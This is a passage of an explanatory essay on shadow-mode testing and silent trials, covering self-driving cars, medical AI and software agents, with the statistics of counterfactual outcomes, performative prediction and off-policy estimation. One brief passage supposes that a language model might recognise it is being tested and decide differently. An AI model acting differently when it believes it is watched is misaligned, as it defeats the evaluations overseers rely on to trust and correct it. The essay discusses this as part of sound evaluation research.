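# Whether shadow-mode evidence predicts how an autonomous system behaves once it acts

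## What it means to observe a system without letting it act

Shadow mode tests an autonomous system on live inputs without carrying out any of its decisions. In the best-known case, a person drives a car while onboard software uses data from cameras and other sensors to continuously compute how it would steer, brake and accelerate. A computer records these decisions, but only the driver controls the car.

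Suppose the car ahead slows down on a road with two lanes each way. The driver passes it in the left lane, but the software would have stayed behind and braked. The engineers have the sensor data, the software's proposal, the driver's manoeuvre and the rest of the trip, on which nobody was hurt, but they have no record of a trip on which the software braked. The car behind might have stopped in time or hit the bumper. Statisticians call this missing result a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if someone had taken an action that nobody took, and extra cameras cannot record it. Braking by the software has real results only in the acting phase, the period after the developers connect the software to the controls.

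### Cars, hospitals and software agents

Car testers have a practical reason to work this way. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, point out that a statistical proof of safety by distance driven would take billions of test kilometres before the first sale. Private cars cover such distances anyway, and silent software can ride along in them. In Germany the engineers Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a scheme of this sort under the name "virtual assessment of automation in field operation". Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed and implemented it. A virtual car runs in parallel with the real one. It gets the real sensor readings but has no connection to the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The real driver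 and the virtual car decide at the same moment and independently of each other. (The virtual car has a limited lifetime, since the sensors stay with the real one.)

The scheme stores only disagreements that look dangerous. As Weber and colleagues describe it, the software first compares the path it would have taken with the path the human took, and passes a case on only if the two positions differ by more than a set threshold. A second step works out what was really on the road, because a sensor error can also produce a disagreement. A third step scores how dangerous the virtual car's behaviour looks, and the remaining cases go into a database. If the driver and the software make the same mistake at the same moment, the first step drops the case.

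Tesla brought the term "shadow mode" to a wide public. In October 2016, the company announced that it was fitting every car it built with the hardware for full self-driving (Tesla, 2016). Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that the software would at first run in shadow mode, gathering data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been in control. Tesla described the method most clearly in a later letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International reprinted in February 2018. In shadow mode, Tesla wrote, "features run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The company said it had a fleet of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and data from billions of miles of driving. It compared the features running in shadow mode with Autopilot, the driver assistance system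 it already sold, and with the way people actually drive.

The industry has since used the term loosely. The Chinese trade journalist Su Qingtao describes it as covering, among other things, automatic triggers that upload data when, for example, the radar detects an object and the camera does not. Such triggers are a sensible way to collect training data, but they involve no proposed action, so they yield no evidence about how the system would drive. Su also complains that many companies treat every disagreement with the driver as a software error, although drivers make errors too.

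In medicine this arrangement is usually called a silent trial. *The silent trial*, an account of one such test, defines it as running a model on current patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. The model in that test predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants, and doctors treated the infants as they otherwise would have. Tikhomirov, Semmler, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 such studies among 891 candidates. The studies varied widely in their terminology and in what they recorded. Nearly all reported statistical accuracy, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on the spot had established about the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The record of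 later outcomes is therefore often thin or missing.

Software agents are a newer case. An agent that maintains a code repository can open issues, edit files or post comments, and programmers call any such change a write. *Safe Rollout*, guidance from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a series of stages for introducing these agents. At first, an agent only reports. In the next stage, called "staged" mode, it proposes writes that maintainers can preview but the system does not execute. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later. Staged mode is effectively shadow mode, but GitHub uses the word "shadow" for the following stage, in which the agent writes to a disposable copy to test whether the writes work.

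A preview also differs from a silent trial in that the maintainer is meant to read the agent's suggestions, while doctors in a silent trial don't see the predictions. If the maintainer sees a good suggestion and carries it out by hand, the agent has affected the repository, and the later record no longer shows what people do without the agent.

The practice also exists outside machine learning. In a European air traffic programme described in CORDIS, the EU's research database, control centres processed all live radar and flight-plan data in shadow mode, "without direct impact on air traffic". The programme listed live trials as a separate technique.

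### Policies and loops

A policy is the rule a system or person uses to choose an action in a given situation. The rule can be written down ("brake when the gap falls below two seconds") or learned, as in a neural network or a driver's habits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes policies as "the behavior of an agent".

Every shadow-mode record involves two policies. One is the silent system's, and the other, the logged policy, is that of whoever was in control during the recording. In the overtaking example that was the human driver, and in a hospital it is the doctors. It can also be an earlier automated system, which Wang's scheme allows to drive while its successor runs silently. Tesla's comparison with Autopilot works similarly. The logged policy affects which situations appear in the record. If a driver avoids tight merges, the recording will contain few of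 them, whatever the silent software would have done.

In an open-loop test, the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test they do. If the system brakes, the gap to the car ahead grows, and its next decision starts from that larger gap. A closed-loop test can run on a real road, on a test track or in a simulator. Shadow mode is open-loop, even though its inputs are live. If the software proposes braking but the driver moves into the left lane instead, the cameras show the left lane one second later.

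Weber and colleagues count this as a major drawback of the method. In their example, the virtual car and the human driver see the same traffic but choose different paths. Another road user, whose recorded movements fitted the human's path, carries straight on and runs into the virtual car. The danger score registers a collision and classifies the software as unsafe, although a real road user could have reacted to a real car. Someone then has to filter out such cases by hand. An open loop can also make a system look better than it is. In the overtaking example, if the software had braked so late that it needed an emergency stop a second later, it would never have faced that emergency.

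### Four things that are not shadow mode

A simulator computes both the situation and the consequences of each action, so it can close the loop, but its results are only as good as its models of roads, sensors and other people. Shadow mode takes the situation from the world and leaves out the consequences. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, describe their method as combining the safety of simulation with the validity of field testing. The claim of validity holds for the inputs, but a field test also includes the effects of the car's own actions, which silent testing omits. One remedy is to combine the two methods, as Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) do in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*. They start from the recorded scene and simulate how the surrounding traffic would react to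 the silent function. From that point on, the evidence comes from simulation and depends on the driver models.

Testing a model on old records is the method most similar to a silent trial. A hospital can run a new model over last year's admissions without waiting for new patients, and this test is also open-loop. But *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that shadow-mode data reflect the case mix, the variation in how staff acquire images and the workflow of the place where the model will run, which archived training data may miss. When the hydronephrosis model moved from old data to its first silent trial, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials and retrospective evaluation as separate forms of evidence, both useful before anyone pays for a randomised trial.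 Silent trials have more realistic inputs, but they are no better than old records at showing what would have happened if staff had acted on the model's advice.

In supervised operation, unlike in shadow mode, the system drives while a human watches and takes over when necessary. The terms are easy to confuse because DeKort (2019), in *End Public ‘Shadow’ Driving!*, uses "shadow driving" to mean supervised operation, in which a person lets go of the steering wheel on a public road to see how the system performs. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car that can operate either way. In its measurement mode, the software can run as a "ghost" with every actuator interface disconnected. In its autonomous mode, the car steers and brakes itself while a safety driver can override it.

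Regulators count shadow-mode driving and supervised testing separately. Companies testing with a safety driver reported about 2.05 million autonomous miles on California's public roads in the period that the California DMV (2019) summarised, up from roughly 500,000 in the period before. In its letter covering that earlier period, Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in the state, alongside its billions of miles of customer driving. Supervised testing also leaves a different gap in the record. The system's actions have real consequences until the human intervenes, but nobody learns what would have happened in the next few seconds without the intervention.

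Finally, in a limited release, the system acts for a small group of users before everyone else gets it. Tesla also did this. In a September 2016 press call transcribed by Electrek, its chief executive, Elon Musk, described an early-access group of roughly 1,000 customers around the world who tried a new version of Autopilot before the full rollout. A thousand cars is a small sample compared with a fleet of hundreds of thousands running the system silently, but those cars actually braked and other drivers had to respond.

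### What people decide on the strength of it

The limits of shadow-mode evidence matter when important decisions rely on it, and Musk had regulatory approval in mind from the start. *Tesla's New Autopilot Will Run in 'Shadow Mode'* (The Verge, 2016) reports that he told journalists the data would show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars", and that regulators would then be comfortable approving the system. But a system's accident rate depends on what happens when it acts, and Musk proposed to establish the software's rate from cars in which it took no action.

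Hospitals use silent trials to decide whether an AI tool can move to the next stage. In the orthopaedic guide, silent evaluation is the second stage, and teams must document safety stress tests before they apply for the third. The eye-care trade magazine mivision quotes Melissa McCradden, who leads a collaboration writing guidance for silent trials, as wanting them to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. But Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidelines for conducting them, so two hospitals can both report a completed silent trial and mean different things by it.

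The decision is often whether to grant a system one more permission, rather than whether to release it. GitHub's ladder works this way, as did Tesla's September 2016 plan for radar braking, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*. Radar tends to mistake overhead signs and bridges for obstacles, so the cars were to take no action at first. They would record the locations of stationary objects, compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Once the data indicated that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly.

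Tesla's bridge example is about as strong as this reasoning gets. If driver after driver passes under a bridge unharmed, braking for it was unnecessary, and no car has to brake to establish that. But the data doesn't show how the driver behind would react to a car that brakes for no visible reason, or whether the person at the wheel would pay less attention once the car braked by itself. Tesla's move from silent observation to mild braking, like a hospital's move from a silent trial to a live alert, therefore relies on assumptions beyond the record.

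## The inference from silent observation to action, premise by premise

Developers use shadow-mode results to support three kinds of claim. A decision claim, the most modest, is about what the system would do in a given situation, such as brake or flag a patient. An outcome claim adds what would happen as a result. A rate claim is about how often failures would occur over months of acting. Musk's prediction about accident rates was a rate claim. Tesla's list of harmless bridges required much less inference, since drivers had already passed those bridges safely.

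People usually use the same log to support all three, so it is easy to confuse them. Suppose a silent model flagged 40 patients last month and 30 of them later deteriorated. The hospital can tell from this which patients the model would have flagged, but not how many of the 30 would have stayed well if a doctor had come early. It can tell even less about how many patients will die next year with the model switched on.

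### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument for a rate claim runs as follows:

1. During the silent period, the system reached certain decisions in certain situations.
2. It will decide in the same way once its decisions take effect (the same-decision premise).
3. Engineers can work out from the record what its unexecuted decisions would have led to (the known-outcomes premise).
4. People and institutions will behave as they did during the silent period (the unchanged-response premise).
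5. The system will meet the same situations once it acts, and about as often (the same-situations premise).
6. Its failure rate in the acting phase will therefore be close to the rate that engineers calculate from the silent record.

Only the first line of the argument is an observation. A claim about what the system would decide in a recorded situation also needs the same-decision premise, but no others. A claim about outcomes needs that premise and known outcomes, as well as an unchanged response if it concerns the future. A claim about how often a failure will occur needs all four premises, because the rate depends on how often the system gets into the situation that triggers the failure.

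When a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support, but the evidence can either overstate or understate how well the system would perform. For example, the virtual collision that Weber and colleagues describe made the software look worse than it may be.

### The argument in symbols

Let $\mu$ be the logged policy and $\pi$ the new system's policy. A "world" $W$ is the set of rules that determine how one situation leads to the next and what cost each action has, including the habits of other people. $W_\mu$ is the world after it has adjusted to the logged policy, and $W_\pi$ is the world after it has adjusted to the new one. Let $d(\pi, W)$ be the frequency of each situation when policy $\pi$ acts in world $W$, and let $c_W(s, a)$ be the cost of action $a$ in situation $s$. To count failures, set the cost to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

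The wanted quantity is the expected cost of the new policy's actions over the situations that the new policy itself brings about, in a world that responds to it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d(\pi, W_\pi)}\left[\, c_{W_\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \,\right]$$

Shadow mode samples the situations that the logged policy brought about, in a world used to the logged policy. The decisions are those the system made in silence, and someone has to estimate their costs:

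$$\hat{J} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d(\mu, W_\mu)}\left[\, \hat{c}(s, \pi_{\text{silent}}(s)) \,\right]$$

Each premise removes one difference between the formulas. The known-outcomes premise lets us replace the true cost with $\hat{c}$, and the same-decision premise lets us replace $\pi$ with $\pi_{\text{silent}}$. The unchanged-response premise lets us replace $W_\pi$ with $W_\mu$. The same-situations premise lets us replace the mix of cases that $\pi$ will produce with the mix that $\mu$ produced.

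A longer silent run doesn't fix any of this, because more data brings the estimate closer to $\hat{J}$ without reducing any difference between $\hat{J}$ and $J$.

Part of this algebra comes from the study of performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a model $\phi$ that is already in use with a candidate $\theta$. They write $D(\phi)$ for the data that arise while $\phi$ is in use, and split the candidate's eventual risk, its average loss after release, into two parts:

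$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \left[\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) \,\right]$$

A silent trial can estimate the term before the bracket, which is the candidate's loss on today's data. The bracket contains the change caused by the candidate's release, which is absent from today's data no matter how much is collected.

The bracket may be small, though. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure the strength of the response by a number $\epsilon$, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. The bracket vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. It is also small if $\epsilon$ is small, the candidate resembles the old model, and the loss varies smoothly with the data. Engineers can therefore trust silent results more for a minor update to a system that already acts than for a first release. But $\epsilon$ describes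 how the data respond when the model in use changes, and a silent run doesn't change it, so engineers have to get $\epsilon$ from somewhere else.

### Drift, feedback and reaction

Three different processes can make the acting phase unlike the silent period.

Ordinary drift is change that would have happened anyway, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a city rebuilding a junction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's mix of patients whether or not the hospital uses a model.

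Feedback occurs when a system's actions change the situations it encounters, while the rules of the world stay fixed. When a car brakes, for example, the gap ahead lengthens, but the road surface and other drivers' habits stay the same. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies feedback as the root cause of some classic failures in systems that learn by copying an expert.

Reaction occurs when the system's actions change the rules by which its environment responds. Drivers might learn that automated cars always yield and start cutting in front of them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) mentions pedestrians and other cars that behave differently around self-driving vehicles, so that the environment no longer matches the one the designers had in mind.

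Feedback and reaction can be hard to tell apart, since both may involve people. A useful test is whether a perfect simulator of the world as it was during the silent period would reproduce the behavior. It would reproduce feedback, such as the driver behind braking because the car ahead brakes, as that driver always has. It would miss a reaction, such as a driver starting to keep twice the distance after a few frights, because that habit is new and could not have been inferred from anything in the silent period.

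Mandal and colleagues use a notation that separates feedback from reaction. They write $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ for the total reward of following policy $\pi$ in a world that has adapted to policy $\mu$. This already includes feedback, because $\pi$ chooses the actions and those actions affect which situations it faces next. Going from $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ to $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$ adds only the world's reaction to $\pi$ in place of its reaction to $\mu$.

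They also give a toy example with two actions and only one situation, so no action can lead to a different situation. With the constant in their formula set to 0.2, a policy that takes action A a share $\theta$ of the time receives a reward of $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ for A and $0.5 + 0.2\theta$ for B. Suppose the logged policy always chose B. The reward for either action is then 0.5, so a silent system that would always choose A looks as good as the policy it is to replace. Once the system acts, $\theta$ rises to 1 and its reward is 0.3, two fifths below the forecast, even though the record was accurate and the situation never changed.

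Data alone are rarely enough to identify the process behind a shift. Statisticians commonly classify shifts by whether the inputs change or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, but these categories don't identify the cause. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a triage system changes which patients arrive, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. The patients are reacting to the system, but in the hospital's figures the change would look much like the effect of an ageing population.

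Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish drift that a model causes from any other kind. Their detector divides incoming cases into groups, assigns each group a prediction regardless of any model's output, and swaps the predictions at intervals. If certain cases become more common in step with the swaps, the predictions are the cause. In their simulations, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. It works only if the predictions reach people or systems that can respond to them, so it cannot run in shadow mode.

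The world may also react slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models worlds that adjust to a new policy step by step, with each state depending partly on the one before. In such a world, a silent forecast that matched the first week of acting well could be badly wrong by the sixth month, which matters most for claims about rates.

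### A forecast that passes, and how to break it

The inference is valid in some cases. Suppose a program forecasts each evening whether the air at a roadside weather station will fall below freezing overnight. It runs silently for a winter, and an engineer checks each forecast against the thermometer the next morning. The road authority then starts publishing the forecasts.

The thermometer records the temperature whatever the program predicted, so the "known outcomes" premise holds. Neither tonight's forecast nor anyone who reads it can change tomorrow's temperature. A fixed program also computes the same answer from the same readings whether or not anyone sees it. Apart from drift, such as an unusual winter or a replaced sensor, the program's score in silent operation is a fair estimate of its score once its forecasts are public.

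Much of the theory of forecasting assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues call a target "forecast-invariant" if its probabilities do not depend on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a related distinction that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani drew in 1954 between public predictions, which may change events, and private ones, which have no causal power and include every prediction made in shadow mode.

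Now suppose the program decides whether to send out a gritting lorry, and is judged by the number of crashes. On one freezing night the supervisor left the road ungritted and a car skidded, whereas the program would have sent the lorry. Gritting would not have changed the thermometer reading, but nobody knows whether it would have prevented the skid, so the premise of known outcomes fails. If the supervisor gritted the road on some similar nights, statisticians may be able to estimate from the log how likely a skid would have been with grit.

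Suppose next that engineers know exactly what salt does for every car. The program grits twice as often as the supervisor did, and by February the depot is empty on some of the coldest evenings. The supervisor never ran low, so the silent record contains no such evening. Salt still melts ice and drivers drive as before, but the premise that the program will face the same situations as the supervisor has failed because the program's own gritting emptied the depot. Further errors can then accumulate.

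Even if the depot has unlimited salt, drivers can still make the forecast wrong. Once they learn that the road is always gritted, more of them choose it on freezing nights and fewer slow down. The crash figures in the record came from cautious drivers, so the unchanged-response premise fails here.

The reaction to a forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. In a stylised example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always works. There are therefore few cases when the forecast is for many, and many when it is for few. A silent model that always predicts many cases would be right every time in a period when nobody imposes distancing. Once policymakers follow it, the same prediction would be wrong every time, although the public would be better off.

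Grunberg and Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published prediction, some prediction will come true even after publication. The theorem does not apply to the stylised policymakers, because their response jumps at one half. Even where it applies, it guarantees only that a self-consistent prediction exists. To find one, a forecaster has to know how people respond to published predictions, and none are published during a silent period.

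Boeken and colleagues propose another way to handle the reaction to a forecast, which is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible measure, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of measure, and nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome, then the target no longer depends on the forecast. But policymakers choose only one measure, so the forecast for the other remains unchecked, and the known-outcomes premise is again in doubt.

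The same-decision premise was easy to justify for a fixed program. It is harder to justify if the road authority replaces the program with a language model that can read in its own logs that no lorry has ever left the depot. Such a model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and decide differently as a result.

### What a silent trial does establish

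Silent observation is good at finding drift, and the infant hydronephrosis trial is a clear example. The model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen kidney with an obstruction a higher score than a randomly chosen kidney without one, so a model that scores every kidney alike gets 0.5.

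The higher figure came from a held-out fifth of the original data. The lower one came from a silent run between August and December 2020, in which a research team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested the model on 523 kidney observations from 150 patients. The model flagged every kidney at the alarm threshold, which the team had set in advance, aiming to catch 90% of obstructions.

*The silent trial* describes three possible causes of the drop in AUC. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61. The balance between left and right obstructed kidneys had shifted. The images also looked different, even after identical cropping and normalisation. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images had been JPEGs, while the trial's images were PNGs. When they saved the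 new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side, so the file format accounted for nearly all of the drop.

The score of 0.85 came from the same patients the team had used to diagnose the fault, so it is weak evidence that the fault was fixed. The researchers then retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial with 202 other patients. The model scored 0.91, which is good evidence that it now ranked new patients well. It did less well at its threshold, where it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys without an obstruction, compared with about a third in the original test.

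None of this was an effect of acting, because the clinicians never saw a prediction and the model could not have changed its patients, their scans or their treatment. Blinding rules out feedback and reaction, so any failure in a silent trial must have another cause. After release, the effects of acting mix with those other causes. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, warn that if an alert leads doctors to prevent the event it predicts, the model's measured accuracy may fall even though the patients are doing better.

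The trial's definition of an obstruction would cause a similar problem. *The silent trial* counts a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement. During the silent period that judgement was independent of the model. If surgeons later see the model's score and rely on it, their decisions to operate will match its predictions more often, and the AUC could rise without any child being better off.

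Other silent trials have found smaller losses. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks, each predicting whether a laboratory result would be abnormal. All 12 had AUCs 0.01 to 0.08 lower than on past data. One likely reason is that some data fields in the archive were not available at the moment of prediction. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model sorts children's hospital stays into short and long, and its accuracy fell from 0.88 on past records to 0.776 over six silent months with 1,052 admissions. The error rate almost doubled, though the paper describes the silent results as consistent with the earlier test.

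*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a comparable benefit for robots and other embodied agents. In its software-upgrade experiments, faults in which a component kept retrying unstably appeared only under the live timing of shadow mode, never in isolated tests.

So hospitals have good reason to run silent trials. But shadow-mode data reflect the hospital before deployment, and the orthopaedic guide goes too far when it says they reflect "the true deployment distribution". The two are the same only if the same-situations premise holds. That premise could fail for the Stanford models, which are meant to discourage tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the most predictable results will disappear from the data. Corbin and colleagues therefore recommend using silent scores to make the final decision on deploying a model, but regard the effect of its use on patients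 or operations as the ultimate test.

Shadow mode leaves some questions unanswered because it hides the system's outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that one hospital service ran a chest X-ray system in shadow mode partly to remove the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. This protected patients, but it also meant that the trial could not measure the bias. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* says that a silent trial can time the software but cannot establish whether pathologists would finish sooner with its help.

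### What the published trials measured

The 75 studies that Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed mostly did not test the premises about what happens once a system acts. Nearly all of them reported accuracy scores, which measure how well the outputs match outcomes recorded under existing care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that the studies paid less attention to how staff would interact with the tool, which bears most directly on the unchanged-response premise. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's publication in *Nature Health*, Tikhomirov criticizes some trials for using clinically useless measures and others for doing the bare minimum.

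The review belongs to Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which McCradden leads. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list what the project thinks a silent trial could cover beyond accuracy: data security, the choice of risk thresholds, fairness among local patients, and whether the tool fits into the working day. They also want patients to take part. A hospital could learn a good deal about likely reactions by interviewing its staff during the silent period, but the staff would be giving opinions on a tool that nobody had yet used.

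Studies of what happens after the silent phase are scarce. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis, led by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto, of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early December 2025. The analysis found that researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness.

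## Selection: outcomes are recorded only for actions that were taken

The assumption that outcomes are known is in doubt when the silent system and the person in charge choose different actions, and an evaluation depends on those cases. Suppose a silent system agrees with a hospital's doctors on how to treat 95% of patients. Those patients would get the same treatment either way, so any difference between the system's results and the doctors' must come from the other 5%. The hospital has no record of how that 5% would have fared under the system's choices.

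Many evaluations instead measure whether the system agrees with the doctor. A system that copied its doctors perfectly would get a perfect score, but it would repeat their mistakes and not improve care. A system can also lose points for choosing a different treatment that works equally well.

A more tempting method is to compare patients whose doctors happened to do what the system advised with patients whose doctors did something else. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made this comparison for the AI Clinician in their 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The program recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's choices.

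Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had shown that such a pattern proves little. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors. They trained a similar program on intensive care records and plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They then made the same plot for two absurd policies, random doses and no treatment, and got the same U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies apart.

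The "no treatment" curve only reflects that sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. The trained program's curve looked similar because four of the five dose levels it could recommend were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Random dosing also looks good on this plot, so the plot isn't evidence that the AI Clinician's advice was good, although it could still have been.

### Easy cases and sick patients

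Suppose people choose action B only in the easiest 20% of cases, where it succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 80% it would succeed 60% of the time, but nobody tries it there. An engineer who looks up B in the log finds a success rate of 95%. A system that always chose B would succeed in

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.67$$

of cases, or 67%. Every entry in the log is correct, and the forecast is still 28 points too high.

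Statisticians call the difficulty of the case a confounder, because it influences both the choice of action and the result. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate the problem with old figures on kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive operation succeeded in 83% of another 350. But doctors had mostly used the less invasive operation for small stones, which are easier to treat. Open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). If stone size was the only confounder, giving all 700 patients the same treatment would have produced about 83% success with open surgery and 78% with the less invasive operation, nearly the reverse of the original figures.

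In the best-known medical case, from the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could better decide whom to treat at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible models for healthcare* (2015) that one model had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that the combination was dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average.

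The rule accurately predicted who would die under existing care, but using it to send someone with asthma home could have been fatal. A silent trial would have missed the problem because doctors would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the patients would have kept surviving, and the model would have scored well. The researchers found the rule because that model consisted of rules a person could read. They decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. Caruana's later models let doctors inspect the effect of each factor and correct it.

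### Estimating the missing outcomes

The kidney stone figures could be corrected because doctors had used both treatments on both sizes of stone. Inverse propensity weighting extends the same idea to logs with many kinds of situation. The propensity of an action is the chance that the logged policy chooses it in a given situation. The method gives more weight to results of actions that the logged policy rarely chose and the new system would often choose:

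$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ is the action taken, and $r_i$ is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The numerator is the chance that the new policy $\pi$ would choose $a_i$, and the denominator is the action's propensity under the logged policy $\mu$.

To see it work, change the earlier example so that people choose B in 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. The new system always chooses B, so the numerator is 1 whenever the person chose B and 0 otherwise. A log of 1,000 cases would then look like this:

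| Difficulty | Cases | People chose B | B succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 180 | 171 | 1/0.9 | 190 |
| Hard | 800 | 80 | 48 | 1/0.1 | 480 |

B's raw success rate is 219 out of 260, or 84%. People chose B in only one out of ten hard cases, so each hard case where B was chosen counts as ten in the weighted total. The weighted successes add up to 670 out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 67%.

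Large weights make the estimate unstable. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* gives the example of an old recommender that shows an item with probability 0.001 and a new one that would show it with probability 0.1. One click on the item then counts as 100 clicks. Engineers can cap the weights or divide by their sum, which steadies the estimate but introduces some bias.

Another approach is to train a model $\hat{r}$ that predicts the result of any action in any situation, and to average its predictions for the new system's choices. The doubly robust estimator starts with that average and uses the log to correct it. For a system that always makes the same choice $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, the formula is

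$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = \pi(s_i)]}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\,\bigl(r_i - \hat{r}(s_i, a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the person did what the system would have done, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model correctly predicts 95% success for B in easy cases but predicts 80% in hard ones, where the true rate is 60%. Its average prediction is 83%. In the 80 hard cases where people chose B, the model predicted 64 successes and the log contains 48. Multiplying this shortfall of 16 by the weight of ten gives an overprediction of 160 successes per 1,000 cases, which lowers the estimate from 83% to 67%.

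The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct. With correct propensities, the correction removes the model's errors on average. If the model is correct, its errors average out to zero, so wrong propensities do no harm. This protection is lost when both are wrong. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues' outcome model implied no deaths at all in a group where 21% of patients had died. Some of that bias carried over into their doubly robust estimate, which seemed to favour the trained program over the doctors. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used a weighting method with no outcome model.

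### Overlap and hidden causes

Both methods need overlap, meaning that in similar situations the logged policy must sometimes take the actions the new system would take. In the original example, people never chose B in hard cases, so its propensity there is zero and weighting has no records from which to estimate B's outcomes. An outcome model will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from easy cases.

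Missing data can even make an untried action look attractive. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors nearly always treated such patients aggressively and many died anyway, so treatment was associated with death in the data, which included almost no cases where these patients were left untreated.

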